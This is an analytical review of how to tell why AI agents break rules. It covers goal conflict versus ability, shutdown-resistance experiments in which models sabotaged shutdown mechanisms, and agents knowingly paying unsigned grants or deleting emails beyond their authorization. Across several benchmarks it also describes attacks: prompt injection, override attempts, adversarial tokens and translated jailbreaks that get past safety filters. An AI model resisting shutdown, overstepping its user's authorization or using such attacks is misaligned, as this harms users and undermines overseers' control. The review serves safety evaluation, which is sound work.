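*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it kept the tools the same and changed only where the rule appeared. It gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying a grant that still lacked a signature. The agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when it appeared in an internal document. Gemma 4 31B's rate rose from 1.5% to 66.0%. Nearly all the agents could evidently leave a task unfinished when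 the user told them the rule.

Part of that gap may reflect ability. An agent working from the document had to combine the rule with what a work tool showed about the payment, while the user's version supplied both. But few agents had missed the rule. Lee and colleagues also ran the tasks with instructions to see the work through and up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules in these runs, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In a sample that another model reviewed, 89% of the agents had written the rule down before breaking it. In the grant case, Gemma 4 12B noted that an emergency payment route was only for payments the bank had returned, and then used it anyway. When the user stated the rule, the same model kept to it through all six reminders.

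Persistence directly tests for goal conflict because it leaves the rule and the facts unchanged. It raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% for rules in documents and from 4.7% to 8.5% for rules from the user. It also nearly doubled the typical number of tool calls, so some agents could have lost track of the rule in longer runs. But in half of the cases where only the persistent agent broke the rule, it did so before receiving any reminder. One model, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools, so it sometimes appeared to obey only because it failed to do the job.

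### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

An able agent can also break a rule because it can't tell which of two instructions takes priority. This possibility became important in a dispute over shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 models simple tasks and set up a mechanism to shut them down before they finished. Across more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

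*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested whether unclear instructions could explain such behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work through a series of maths problems and was told partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. The researchers counted it as complying only if it asked for the next problem at once.

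With no guidance about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the opening message warned of a possible shutdown and told the model to allow it, and to 100% when the message added that allowing shutdown took precedence over every other instruction. It stayed at 100% when the researchers told Gemini that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown request came only after the maths was finished. With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run.

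The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because in many of the other runs it only tried to save its work or submit its answers early. The clearest message also told the model to keep asking for problems. The researchers had noticed that it sometimes stopped using its tools, apparently mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore misunderstanding. Gemini could obey, but the original set-up gave it two instructions from the same user without ranking them, much like the airline clauses that allow one ticket change and forbid another.

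Changing the instructions does not fully settle the cause, though. Stating a priority both clarifies a rule and strengthens it, so a model that had understood the original request but gave more weight to its task would also comply once told that shutdown takes priority. *Why did my model do that*, a post on diagnosing model behaviour, describes this as a general weakness of such experiments. Changing one thing is the most effective check its authors found, but it is hard to know what the change altered.

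One critic made a similar objection in the comments on the Google DeepMind post, arguing that the models do work out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but that an explicit order outweighs this reasoning. Someone replying for the investigators accepted that a model may reason this way about the task at hand, but denied that the experiment was evidence of a general drive to survive.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4's violations. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, an earlier account of the shutdown experiments, includes an instruction to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which leaves little doubt about which instruction comes first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after a clarification of this kind. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown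 took priority over literally anything else. Grok 4 was clearly able to comply, and the milder wording had already told it what to do, so goal conflict is the more likely explanation for most of its violations.

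## When does a violation come from unfamiliar input?

An agent may break a rule when a request is unlike those in its training, even if it can follow the rule and the rule doesn't conflict with its task. To find out whether unfamiliarity was the cause, testers compare results on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but the two sets usually differ in other ways too.

Distribution shift comes in two kinds. Sometimes rare cases become common. If a storm grounds an airline's flights, its AI agent gets many more questions about missed connections, which it handles less well than ordinary bookings. It makes more mistakes overall, although it is no worse than before at any one kind of request. At other times, the correct answer to the same kind of case changes. The airline may rewrite its cancellation policy, or a harmless word may become slang for a drug, so that a filter trained on the old meaning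 lets harmful messages through. Training on more of last year's missed connections would help in the storm, but training on last year's cancellations would teach the agent the old policy.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure how much each kind of shift contributes to a drop. Let P be the distribution of cases in training and Q the distribution in use. For an input x, let R_P(x) be the model's average error on such inputs under training conditions, and R_Q(x) its average error on them in use. These two errors can be compared only for inputs that occur in both settings. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

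s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in training and in use. To estimate S, the researchers train a classifier to predict which setting an input came from, and give more weight to inputs it cannot assign to either one. The total rise in error is the sum of three terms, where E_S[R_P] is the average of R_P over inputs drawn from S.

| Term | What makes it large | Possible remedy |
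|---|---|---|
| E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | Difficult inputs from training have become more common | Give those inputs more weight in training |
| E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] | The same inputs now lead to more errors | Collect new labelled examples or add missing information |
| E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training | Collect examples of those inputs |

Suppose harmful prompts fall into two categories, familiar and rare, and a filter catches 95% of the familiar ones and 60% of the rare ones. On a test set with 90% familiar and 10% rare prompts, it catches 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. In use, half of the harmful prompts are rare, so it should catch 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, but it catches only 60%. The new mix explains 14 points of the drop (91.5 − 77.5), and the other 17.5 points (77.5 − 60) come from lower catch rates within one or both categories.

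The split depends somewhat on the method. Suppose the filter in use catches 80% of familiar prompts and 40% of rare ones, which also gives 60% overall. The shared distribution is then about 79% familiar and 21% rare, and the method of Cai and colleagues attributes 15.5 points to the mix of prompts and 16 to the changed relation. The mix now counts for slightly more because the method measures part of its effect with the new catch rates, which are further apart than the old ones.

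The relation can change even when the right answers haven't, because the familiar prompts may have become harder in some way that the label "familiar" doesn't record. In an example from census data, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict who had a job in West Virginia, without data on people's education. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a changed relation. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

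They also tested the remedies for a changed mix. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was right 66% of the time for the general population, and 73% after they added people of all ages to its training data. Another model was trained on people of all ages, but too many of them were young. Giving more weight to the older people already in its training data raised its accuracy from 69% to 80%.

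### Ten filters and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filter models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects contamination, meaning that test prompts, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A contaminated filter could recognise the public prompts even if it were not good at detecting harm.

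But the public set also had a larger share of harmless prompts, about 38% compared with about 7% in the new set, so a filter that lets nearly everything through would score much better on the public set. The table below estimates how much of each drop this difference explains, assuming that each filter handles harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

| Filter | Public prompts | New prompts | Points lost to the mix | Points left over |
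|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 0.1 | 57.1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 2.4 | 43.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 19.7 | 8.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 23.7 | 2.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 4.9 | 1.6 |

Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points, but nearly all of that comes from the different mix of prompts in the two sets. It caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's small drop is less impressive than it looks, because the model correctly labelled only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, and a filter that labelled prompts at random would show no drop. In 11.1% of cases, Granite Guardian replied to the prompt instead of labelling it.

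The mix explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop, and the new set's margin of error, about eight points, is far too small to account for it. The remaining explanations are contamination and difficulty. Many of the public prompts are openly harmful requests, whereas most of the new ones are harmful requests framed as ordinary business or research. Young also cites this difference as a reason for the gap and accepts that the study cannot prove contamination.

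The public jailbreaks are evidence against contamination as a general explanation, because they had circulated online before the test and the ten filters together still got more than half of them wrong. However, training on the same collections could explain why Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts. A tester could check this by writing new prompts as blunt as the public ones, and disguised versions of the public ones. A contaminated filter should do worse on the new blunt prompts than on the old blunt ones. If difficulty is the cause, the filter should do about equally well on both and worse on the disguised ones.

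### Typos, rewording and attacks

In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) avoided much of this problem by altering the same 100 harmful prompts in different ways. They tested 15 models as filters. One attack used a program to search for meaningless tokens (pieces of text) that make a filter miss a harmful prompt. The averages below are for all 15 models.

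| Version of the prompts | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|
| Original | 7% |
| A random typo in each keyword | 17% |
| The most effective kind of typo for each prompt | 31% |
| Indirect wording, written by hand | 30% |
| One searched-for token added | 45% |
| Four searched-for tokens added | 96% |

Random typos therefore lowered the filters' scores by about 10 points, and a single token found by search lowered them by about 37. Anyone can make a typo by accident, but hardly anyone would add such a token without meaning to fool the filter. Choosing the most damaging kind of typo lowered scores by 24 points. Each kind also occurs in honest messages, so much of that loss comes from the choice and not from the unfamiliar spelling. The loss from an attack isn't fixed, since using four tokens brought it close to the maximum.

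A low miss rate can also be misleading if a test includes only harmful prompts, because the test won't show how often a model flags harmless ones. The four Granite Guardian models tested here missed at most 2% of the harmful prompts with random typos, but they flagged between 10% and 50% of harmless prompts with such typos. The other models flagged at most 3%. The Granite Guardian models apparently treated odd spelling as a sign of danger, which protects against misspelled attacks but also blocks harmless prompts from people who type badly.

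Bassani and Sanchez also used rewording to check whether models had seen a jailbreak before. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of harmful prompts placed inside a well-known jailbreak template, even when the researchers chose the most effective version for each prompt. When the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic, the same models missed between 29% and 98%. The researchers concluded that the models may have seen the original template, or something similar, in training. That is plausible, particularly because these models also flagged most harmless requests inside the original template. But 14 of the 15 models tested missed more prompts after the rewording, so the new template was probably also a stronger attack. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate, for example, rose from 15% to 68%.

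### The same request in another language

Translating a request changes how familiar it is to a model but leaves its meaning much the same, so translation is a useful test of distribution shift. Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that translation alone raised GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers. They also tested deliberate attacks, which combined the translated requests with a jailbreak published online. Without the jailbreak, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests in high-resource languages, which are plentiful on the web, and to 15% in low-resource languages, which are scarce there. The jailbreak raised those rates to 82% and 79%, so the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared.

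Confusing the two scenarios can distort comparisons over time. Deng and colleagues' 2023 success rates for ChatGPT in Swahili were 83% for requests that included the jailbreak and 8% for translation alone. Marx and Dunaiski compared the 83% with the low success of translation alone in their 2026 tests, and credited the difference to recent changes to guardrails. Comparing translation alone in both years gives little evidence of progress in Swahili, since DeepSeek's rate in the newer test was 13% and the other models stayed below 10%.

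Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages, with plain requests and attacks measured separately. On plain harmful requests from one standard collection, the gap between languages had almost closed for the two commercial models. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers between 3% and 8% of the time, depending on the language, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 1.5% and 6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ranged from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali.

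The gap between languages reopened under attack. With one jailbreak, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 5% of the time in Turkish and 82% in Bengali, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was zero in English and 47.5% in Swahili. Similar results on plain requests therefore don't show that a model's safety training is equally strong in every language. Llama 3.1 8B did worse in English, where the same jailbreak drew unsafe answers 94.5% of the time, compared with 60% in Telugu.

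A model may not understand an attack in a language it knows poorly, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read encoded requests. When Deng and colleagues translated the jailbreak as well as the request, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English fell from 81% to 59%, and it fell most in low-resource languages. They suggested that ChatGPT had not fully understood the translated instructions.

Lack of ability can also make a model look less safe, depending on how testers count successful attacks. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three small open models in 18 languages. Under plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training data to more than 70% in those with less. In Zulu it was 97%. But Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer except a refusal as a successful attack, which could include confused, useless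 replies. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. Testers could check for this by giving the model a harmless rule in Zulu, such as a limit on answer length. If it breaks that rule too, its trouble with Zulu probably goes beyond gaps in its safety training.

### Robust, or just better?

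A model may do well on unfamiliar inputs because it copes well with unfamiliarity, or because it is better at everything. Effective robustness separates the two. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it as the accuracy a model has on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

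Here acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted-test accuracy expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. The researchers estimate β by fitting a line to the results of many standard models.

In their example, one model falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted test, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly ahead, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only five. Suppose standard models that score 80% and 90% on the ordinary test typically get 70% and 80% on the shifted one. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4.

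Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. For models without special robustness training, accuracy on a standard picture test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of that test. Most methods meant to improve robustness helped little with natural shifts such as new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, but this gave at most about two points on several of the tests and did not always work. One model trained on 300 million pictures did slightly worse than its accuracy on the standard test predicted.

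A training method can make a classifier less accurate on shifted data and still give it positive effective robustness, if the classifier does better on that data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on small changes between video frames. But for a common type of classifier, this training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method produces.

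There isn't yet a good baseline for how accurate a filter model should be on new prompts, given its accuracy on public ones. Across the nine filters whose scores Young lists in full, the correlation between the two is only about 0.2, too weak to predict one from the other. A useful baseline would need many more filters, and new prompts that match the public ones in difficulty and in the share that are harmless.

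### Testing without the training data

All of these methods assume that testers know which inputs are unfamiliar. Usually only the developer knows what data a model was trained on, and the method of Cai and colleagues needs a sample of it. Outside testers have to rely on substitutes, and each can fail in a different way.

New prompts can't have been in the training data, but they may be harder than the old ones, as in Young's test. Paraphrases of known prompts stay closer to the originals, but the reworded jailbreak template shows that a paraphrase can be a stronger attack. Both methods work better when testers measure how hard the new prompts are, for instance by giving them to people or to filters whose training data is public.

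A language's scarcity on the web is another proxy for how unfamiliar an input is. Deng and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use for training. That share indicates how much text in the language a model probably trained on, but not how many examples of refusal that text included. In tests by Ifebi and colleagues, plain translation into Swahili succeeded 95% of the time against Aya, a multilingual model. The average was only about 35% across a group of languages, including Zulu and Yoruba, that the researchers had ranked as having even less training data than Swahili.

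Testers can also use prompts that people wrote after the model's training ended. This rules out exact copies in the training data, but not similar earlier prompts. Later attacks may also be harder to stop because attackers have learned from earlier failures. If testers train a filter themselves, they know exactly what data it was trained on. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides ten months of dated harmless and jailbreak prompts for this. One filter learned from human labels in the first month and then only from its own labels. It did as well as a filter trained on correct labels for the whole period, so new jailbreaks in that collection seem to have appeared gradually enough for a filter to keep up.

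## How much does an attacker add to the ordinary failure rate?

Testers can measure an attacker's effect with matched pairs. In each pair, an agent does the same task twice with the same model, rule, tools and starting data, but only one run includes an attacker. Over many pairs, the violation rate in the runs without an attacker, or clean runs, is the benign baseline. Subtracting it from the violation rate in the runs with an attacker gives the excess violation rate.

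Suppose two agents each break a rule in 12% of runs under attack. The first also breaks it in 9% of runs without an attack, so the attacker adds only three percentage points, and most of the problem is an ordinary failure to follow the rule. The second never breaks it without an attack, so the attacker adds all 12 points.

### What the clean run should contain

For prompt injection, the clean run is easy to define because it uses the same web page or email without the planted instruction. *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs every attacked case with a clean one of this kind. The two runs may still diverge, since what an agent reads next depends on what it has just done. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) checked for this by replaying the tool calls from clean runs, inserting the injection where it would have appeared, and comparing the result with what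 the model had read in the real attack. For four models, the two texts matched exactly in 85–89% of pairs, because the injection usually arrived before the runs diverged.

When a customer lies to get a forbidden cancellation, the matching clean run is harder to design. The customer could ask honestly for the same cancellation, or ask for something the policy allows. The honest request gives the benign baseline. An allowed request tests whether the agent can do the job or resists attacks only by refusing everyone. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of attacks on a shop's service agent, uses allowed requests. In one attack, a customer tries to get a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, without the approval the policy requires. In the matching clean task, the customer wants the refund on a gift card already in the account. The benchmark's main measure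 is broader than a violation rate, because it also counts a run as a failure if the agent refuses the forbidden action but then doesn't complete an allowed alternative.

Some baselines are practically zero. In *Silent Egress* (2026), planted instructions made a small model contact an attacker's server in nearly nine out of ten runs, but it never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. An agent has no ordinary reason to contact that server, so the raw success rate is a good estimate of how much the attacker adds. Testers who cannot run every case without the attack can rerun a sample that way, as *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) did with 60 cases.

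The baseline matters much more when an agent can fail by mistake. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a form-filling web agent. They rewarded the attacker only when the agent completed a task without an injection but failed the same task with one. The table shows the outcomes of 9,449 pairs of runs.

| | Attacked run succeeded | Attacked run failed |
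|---|---|---|
| Clean run succeeded | 48.9% | 29.1% |
| Clean run failed | 5.5% | 16.6% |

The agent failed in 22.1% of clean runs and 45.7% of attacked runs, a difference of 23.6 points. In 29.1% of pairs, only the clean run succeeded, but some of those failures would probably have happened without an attack because the agent's results vary from run to run. The same variation probably explains the 5.5% of pairs in which only the attacked run succeeded. Subtracting the overall failure rates cancels this variation on average. These figures measure unfinished tasks, not broken rules, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

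### Airline customers with and without a strategy

τ-break, the airline attack benchmark mentioned earlier, compares customers who have a strategy with customers who don't. To build it, Nakash and colleagues picked out the 20 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They ran each task four times per condition, which gives 80 runs. In the main comparison, GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. The strategic customer also had help from other models, which found the relevant policy clauses, suggested a false premise and listed facts to avoid mentioning.

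The strategic customer's violation rate of 70.0% is 27.5 points higher than the plain customer's 42.5%, and this excess is 39% of the violations under attack. That share could understate the strategy's effect. If an elaborate story sometimes led an agent to refuse when it would have given in to a plain request, those cases offset some of the violations that the strategy caused.

Unlike a typical customer, the plain customer still asks for something forbidden and tries to get it, so the 42.5% failure rate applies only to forbidden requests. If one customer in 50 made such a request, and the agent otherwise made no mistakes, it would break the policy in about 0.85% of all conversations. To estimate its losses, an airline would need to know both the failure rate on forbidden requests and how often customers make them.

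Nakash and colleagues also tried several general-purpose attacks on the same tasks.

| Customer's approach | Violation rate | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 42.5% | – |
| Well-known role-play jailbreak | 35.0% | −7.5 |
| Repeated insistence | 47.5% | +5.0 |
| Direct attempt to override the agent's instructions | 47.5% | +5.0 |
| Emotional manipulation | 50.0% | +7.5 |
| Plan based on the policy | 70.0% | +27.5 |

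Without a baseline, a tester might report that the role-play jailbreak worked 35% of the time, even though it did no better than asking directly. The jailbreak may even have made the agent more cautious, but a difference of six runs out of 80 could easily be chance. The three small positive results could also be chance.

GPT-4o against itself was also one of the more favourable cases for the attacker. Nakash and colleagues tested every combination of five models as customers and five as agents. Under attack, the average violation rate rose from 46.7% to 61.1%, and this increase of 14.4 points made up about 24% of the violations under attack. The increase ranged from zero to about 34 points across combinations. All five models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

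In the shop version of the benchmark, the agent had to check a secret code before touching a customer's account. GPT-4o never broke this rule with a plain customer and broke it in 3 of 120 runs (2.5%) with a strategic one. The attacker was responsible for all of the violations but raised the violation rate by only 2.5 percentage points. Testers should report the excess in percentage points as well as a share of violations, because the share can look alarming even when there are few extra violations.

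### When ordinary pressure does more damage

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks with ordinary pressures on newer agents. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, tests whether agents stay within what a user has asked them to do. In one example, a user asks an agent only to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, but the agent deletes some. The deleted emails are promotions, so she loses nothing important.

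The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped. For each, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions went beyond the instruction. They then expanded these cases to 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare, by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. The agent could always finish the task without overstepping, but the software didn't prevent it from overstepping. If the agent had doubts, it could ask a simulated user.

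The airline's policy was written down, but here nothing the agent could read named the forbidden action, so it had to infer the limit from the instruction. Some violations may reflect an instruction that people would also find ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues ran all 286 tasks with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, standing instructions and a way to manage long conversations. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the record of each run, including logs and the final contents of files, and judged whether the agent had taken any of the listed forbidden actions. A person who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing these judgments agreed with 97 of them. In one disagreement, a user had asked for the dates of some shows to be sent to a booking agent, and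 the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket types. The person counted this as overstepping and the model did not. Neither looked for violations outside the list, so the benchmark may miss some.

The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that users can expect an agent to overstep in one in five delegated tasks is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because they modelled the tasks on known failures and built some source of pressure into each.

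The researchers identified 14 such pressures. Twelve are ordinary, such as a vague instruction, a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority who urges the agent on. The other two are malicious injections, in which planted text contains either a command to take the forbidden action or fake permission for it. In 87 pairs of tasks, the researchers kept the instruction, forbidden actions and stakes the same but swapped an ordinary pressure for a malicious one. The table shows how often agents overstepped. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of pressure had the same effect, and the values for single models are adjusted for testing four models.

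| Model | All 286 tasks | Pairs: ordinary pressure | Pairs: malicious injection | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 18.4% | 11.7% | 0.026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 25.1% | 17.2% | 0.013 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 21.6% | 16.5% | 0.032 |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 28.7% | 24.9% | 0.094 |
| All four | 19.2% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 0.002 |

Ordinary pressure led to more violations than malicious injection in every model and every harness. The overall result is also unlikely to be chance, because the researchers analysed it conservatively, averaging the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness within each pair and then comparing the 87 averages. The choice of analysis mattered in a second set of 91 pairs, where only the harmfulness of the forbidden action differed within each pair. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action was harmful and 20.8% when it was not. The p-value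 was 0.12 with one average per pair, but it fell to 0.002 when the researchers treated all 2,184 matched runs as independent, even though the 24 runs of one scenario have a lot in common.

Both sides of each pair contain some pressure, so the 5.9-point difference does not measure how much either side raises the violation rate above that of a calm version of the same task. The injections might have raised it a great deal, and the ordinary pressures slightly more. The difference therefore does not show that attackers matter less than ordinary pressure.

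The injections were also fixed texts, not adjusted to the model or its replies. According to Hashmi and colleagues, current defences typically train agents on injections written in advance, and attackers who adapt to the trained model get past these defences. If the four models were trained this way, AuthorizationBench may have tested the kind of attack the models were best prepared for. *ANGLER* (2026) tested eight models on nine websites. With the same number of attempts, an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts succeeded 713 times, compared with 545 for one that did not.

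A real attacker could also copy the ordinary pressures. AuthorizationBench counts urging by someone without authority as ordinary, but a fraudster can pose as a pushy colleague. Attackers as well as honest people can therefore trigger the weaknesses behind the 23.5%.

Letting the attacker learn did less to disrupt the agents' ordinary work in *ANGLER*. They completed 61.9% of their tasks with no attack, 46.4% with an attacker that did not learn and 44.4% with one that did. The agents failed 38.1% of tasks with no attack and 55.6% with the attacker that learned, so that attack added only 17.5 points to the failure rate.

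### Ability, reasoning and asking first

AuthorizationBench shows no relationship between how often agents finished their tasks and how often they overstepped. If agents overstepped because they lacked ability, those that finished more tasks might be expected to overstep less. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of runs where they finished the task and 19.7% of runs where they did not. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the correlation between completion and overstepping was 0.00. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks, as many as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but overstepped the most.

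This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Most combinations finished between 93% and 97% of tasks, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. Finishing a task also takes different skills from noticing an unstated limit, so ability checks like those described earlier would be a more direct test.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort (p = 0.77). But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. The other two models' rates barely changed. Reasoning may help one model notice a limit and help another justify crossing it, but the experiment did not test this.

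Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. It is only an association, because they did not randomly assign agents to ask. An agent that notices a limit may be more likely both to ask about it and to respect it.

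In 313 runs, an agent both overstepped and asked the user a question. In 214 of these, it first asked only after it had overstepped, too late for the answer to prevent that violation. The simulated user refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, but a busy person might approve one without reading it carefully. Requiring the agent to ask a question in a randomly chosen half of the runs would show whether asking itself helps.

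### What wider access adds

The customers in τ-break can only talk to the agent, but other attackers may be able to edit its memory or instructions. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests three levels of increasing access. At the first level, the attacker controls only what reaches the agent from outside, such as a user's message or a shop's product descriptions. At the second, the attacker can alter the agent's stored history or the results its tools return. At the third, the attacker can rewrite the system prompt.

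The benchmark has 750 tasks in food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Its 15 rules include not paying from someone else's account and not ordering food that contains a user's known allergens. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had broken the rule, and people reviewed its verdicts, correcting fewer than 5%. Overall success rates for the seven agents ranged from about 25% to 60%. The table gives the averages for food delivery.

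| Attacker's access | What the attacker changes | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inputs | User's message | 20.3% |
| Outside inputs | Shop and product information | 11.1% |
| Agent's internal state | Stored history | 56.3% |
| Agent's internal state | Tool results | 74.3% |
| Agent's instructions | System prompt | 69.1% |

The large jump comes between the first and second levels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents trust tool results and their own history much more than outside text. Full control of the system prompt worked no better than false tool results, though it is usually much harder to obtain.

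Each row uses its own set of 50 tasks, and the attacks through user messages cover only seven of the 15 rules, so part of the difference between rows could come from the tasks or rules. The success rates also have no baseline subtracted for how often the agent breaks the same rules without an attacker. That baseline is probably near zero for some rules, such as not querying another customer's orders. But an agent could easily break others with no attacker present, for example by recommending a product that doesn't suit the user.

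The choice of simulated user also matters. When Zheng and colleagues reran the delivery tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1 as the customer, most rates stayed similar, but the success rate of user-message attacks on the GPT-4.1 agent rose from 22% to 38%. That agent also moved from fourth most vulnerable to second by overall attack success rate, although Zheng and colleagues reported only minor fluctuations and no change in the ranking of agents.

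*Risky-Bench* also suggests that whether reasoning helps may depend on both the model and where the misleading text appears, which could explain the mixed effects of reasoning in AuthorizationBench. Four of the models could run with or without explicit reasoning. Turning it on made attacks through the system prompt more successful for all four models in all three areas, by as much as 42 percentage points for Qwen-Plus in travel booking. But it made Claude Haiku 4.5 more resistant to a falsified history, by eight points in each area.

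Nakash and colleagues removed parts of their attack while keeping the airline tasks the same, which gives a cleaner estimate of what one advantage adds. Without the component that picked out the relevant policy clauses, the attack's success rate fell from 70.0% to 55.0%. More than half of the 27.5-point excess therefore depended on analysing the policy. Most airlines publish their rules in full, so every customer has the means to do this analysis.

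### Sharing the blame when causes interact

The excess violation rate can depend heavily on the conditions in which testers measure it. Suppose they run an agent with familiar and unfamiliar input, each with and without an attack, and find these violation rates:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 2% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar input | 6% | 40% |

The failure rate is 2% on familiar input with no attack. The attack alone raises it to 10%, unfamiliar input alone raises it to 6%, and the two together raise it to 40%. How much of that 38-point increase is attributed to the attack depends on the order of testing. The attack adds eight points if testers introduce it first, and 34 if they introduce unfamiliar input first.

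Shapley values solve this by averaging over every possible order. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. For the two causes here, the calculation is:

unfamiliar input = (4 + 30) / 2 = 17 points

attack = (8 + 34) / 2 = 21 points

The two shares always add up to the total rise, which is 38 points here. The method also works for more than two causes, but testers need a violation rate for every combination, which means eight conditions for three causes and 16 for four.

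In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) used Shapley values to explain why a model does worse in a new setting. To create a known difference between two regions, they removed some older patients from intensive care data from the Midwestern United States. They then trained a model on the remaining data to predict deaths and tested it on patients in the South. Using Shapley values, they attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Retraining the model with older patients added to the data shrank the performance gap between the regions by 36.6%. The two figures are similar, but there is no general reason to expect them to match.

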